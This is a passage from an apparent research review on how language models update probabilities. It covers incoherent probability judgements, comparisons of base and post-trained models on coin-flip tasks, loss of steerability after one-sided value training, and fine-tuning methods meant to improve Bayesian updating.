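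### Incoherent judgements from a Bayesian process

When models write their probabilities out, the results can look much less Bayesian. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths, who also ran the iterated-learning experiments, asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked identities such as

P(rain) = P(rain and wind) + P(rain without wind)

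The answers often violated these identities, in ways that resembled human errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats such coherence as a precondition for testing Bayesian updates, since numbers that contradict each other can't form a posterior. It checks for coherence across separate conversations and within a single one.

Zhu and Griffiths nonetheless suggest that a Bayesian process could produce the errors. In a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler, people imagine a few cases, count how many fit, and move the estimate towards 50% because the sample is small. Suppose the true probabilities are 60% for rain, 30% for rain with wind and 30% for rain without wind. If every estimate moves a fifth of the way to 50%, they become 58%, 34% and 34%. The estimates for rain with and without wind then add up to 68%, ten points more than the estimate for rain, even though each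 estimate on its own is a sensible response to a small sample.

So a model that gives incoherent answers may still have done Bayesian inference, and the numbers it writes can be incoherent even when its token probabilities are coherent. The 2024 result may be out of date for simple cases, since Potash found that models from 2026 nearly always gave an event and its negation probabilities that summed to 1.

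### Base and post-trained models on the same task

Very few studies give a base model and its post-trained version the same updating task. Imran and colleagues tested only base models and left post-trained ones to future work. Chlon and colleagues took their main measurements on post-trained models and used a base model for other experiments. Falck and colleagues compared the large GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They found that GPT-3.5 deviated more from Bayesian updating and suggest that instruction tuning was the cause. The two models are similar, but OpenAI hasn't published all the differences between them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

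Gupta and colleagues compare three base models with their post-trained versions. In the table, memory is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all past coin flips when the latest has weight 1 and each earlier flip has γ times the weight of the one after it.

| Model | γ, base | γ, post-trained | Memory, base (flips) | Memory, post-trained (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
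| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

Two of the three instruction-tuned models forgot earlier coin flips faster than their base models did, but Mistral changed a lot in the opposite direction. Three pairs are too few to establish the paper's claim that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. The post-trained models were somewhat better at using a bias stated in the prompt, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads. Post-training may therefore improve how models respond to a description of the coin but worsen how they respond to its flips.

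*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, covering seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It showed the models 100 coin flips one at a time and recorded the probability they gave to heads after each flip. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

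Samanta and colleagues describe this as over-updating, but the prompt included the instruction "Predict the next flip". A model that treats this as an instruction to give its best guess, which Wagner and Abend call response prediction, could put nearly 100% on "heads" even if it has estimated the coin's bias perfectly. Asking for the probability of heads instead would distinguish over-updating from response prediction.

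The results of a second task are harder to explain this way. The models saw a user's ratings of 50 films with the titles hidden, had to work out which of four types the user belonged to, and then predicted another rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably lead to accurate predictions of the rating. The Bayesian reference had more detailed information about each type than the models did, so some gap between its predictions and theirs was inevitable.

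### When instructions stop working

An instruction in the prompt also gives the model evidence about what the user wants. Steerability is how much instructions or examples in the prompt change what a model does. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one side of a disagreement makes it harder to steer towards the other.

They used everyday dilemmas that involve six cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Each dilemma has two reasonable answers, one for each side. For every value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They then asked new questions in three ways:

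- with no mention of a value, to find the model's default
- with an instruction to answer according to one side, to measure steerability
- with a request to identify the answer that expresses one side, to measure recognition

A model passed the second or third test on a question only if it got both sides right. A model that always chose the individualist answer would therefore score zero.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. With all three methods, the models started out highly steerable but became less so as training continued, including on topics the training hadn't covered. With DPO and RLHF, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

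The model's ability to identify the answer an instruction called for declined at about the same rate as its steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify that answer. On a smaller number, it identified the answer but still didn't give it.

The loss was reversible, at least in Llama. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the fully trained versions, whose recognition and steerability scores were near zero, on recognition questions for both sides. After a few updates, both scores exceeded 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording. Still, the quick recovery suggests that training had made the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it.

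A model can become less steerable because its prior has changed, even if it still updates as a Bayesian would. Suppose a model starts with even odds between the individualist and collectivist sides, and an instruction to take the collectivist side multiplies the odds in its favour by 100. The model then takes that side 99% of the time. If training first moves the odds to 1,000 to 1 for individualism, the same instruction also multiplies the odds by 100, but the model takes the collectivist side only 9% of the time.

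One could find out which has happened by comparing how far the instruction moves the log odds before and after training. Dierking and colleagues report which answer had the higher probability, which doesn't show how large the shift was. The recognition errors they found suggest that more than a prior about values has changed, because a model with a strong individualist prior should still be able to identify which answer is collectivist. But a strong tendency to pick one kind of answer could also cause those errors.

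These experiments use an extreme form of training, with one value at a time and only one correct side. GPT-4.1 mini had also already been through post-training, so the experiments show the effect of additional one-sided training, not the full difference between a base model and a normal assistant.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison by separating two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples bring out an ability the model already has, such as answering trivia questions in a certain format. Others require it to set its expectations aside and follow an unfamiliar distribution, such as one person's unusual tastes. Across three model families, ordinary post-training helped with the first use, where the model's prior is right, and tended to hurt the second, where the evidence should overrule the prior.

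### Training models to update

Post-training does not inherently make updating worse. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on many sequences of coin flips, each from a new coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the next flip in this data is heads 8/12 of the time, so the model minimizes log loss by giving the Bayesian forecast of 8/12. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 such sequences. The fine-tuned model satisfied the martingale property more closely than the original but still failed some of the checks.

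Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, that applies the same principle to more than 90 tasks, from individual preferences to lists of random numbers. It trains the model with log loss on varied answers, so the model has to learn from the context which distribution they come from. On held-out datasets, the tuned model often matched the target distribution better than both the base model and the usual post-trained version.

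*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) tests models on recommending flights to a user over several rounds. The models must infer from the user's choices how much price, duration and stops matter to them. Ordinary post-trained models improved little after the first round. The researchers then fine-tuned models to imitate the recommendations of an ideal reasoner, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the task, including the mistakes it made in early rounds.

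Fine-tuning on the program's guesses worked better than fine-tuning on the flights the user preferred. In the first rounds, the user's favourite may depend on tastes not yet revealed, so the correct answer looks arbitrary to the model. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model that imitates it gets practice in using that evidence. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which weren't in the training data. Because the models had already been instruction-tuned, the experiment shows that further post-training can improve updating, but not whether it restored an ability that the base models had.
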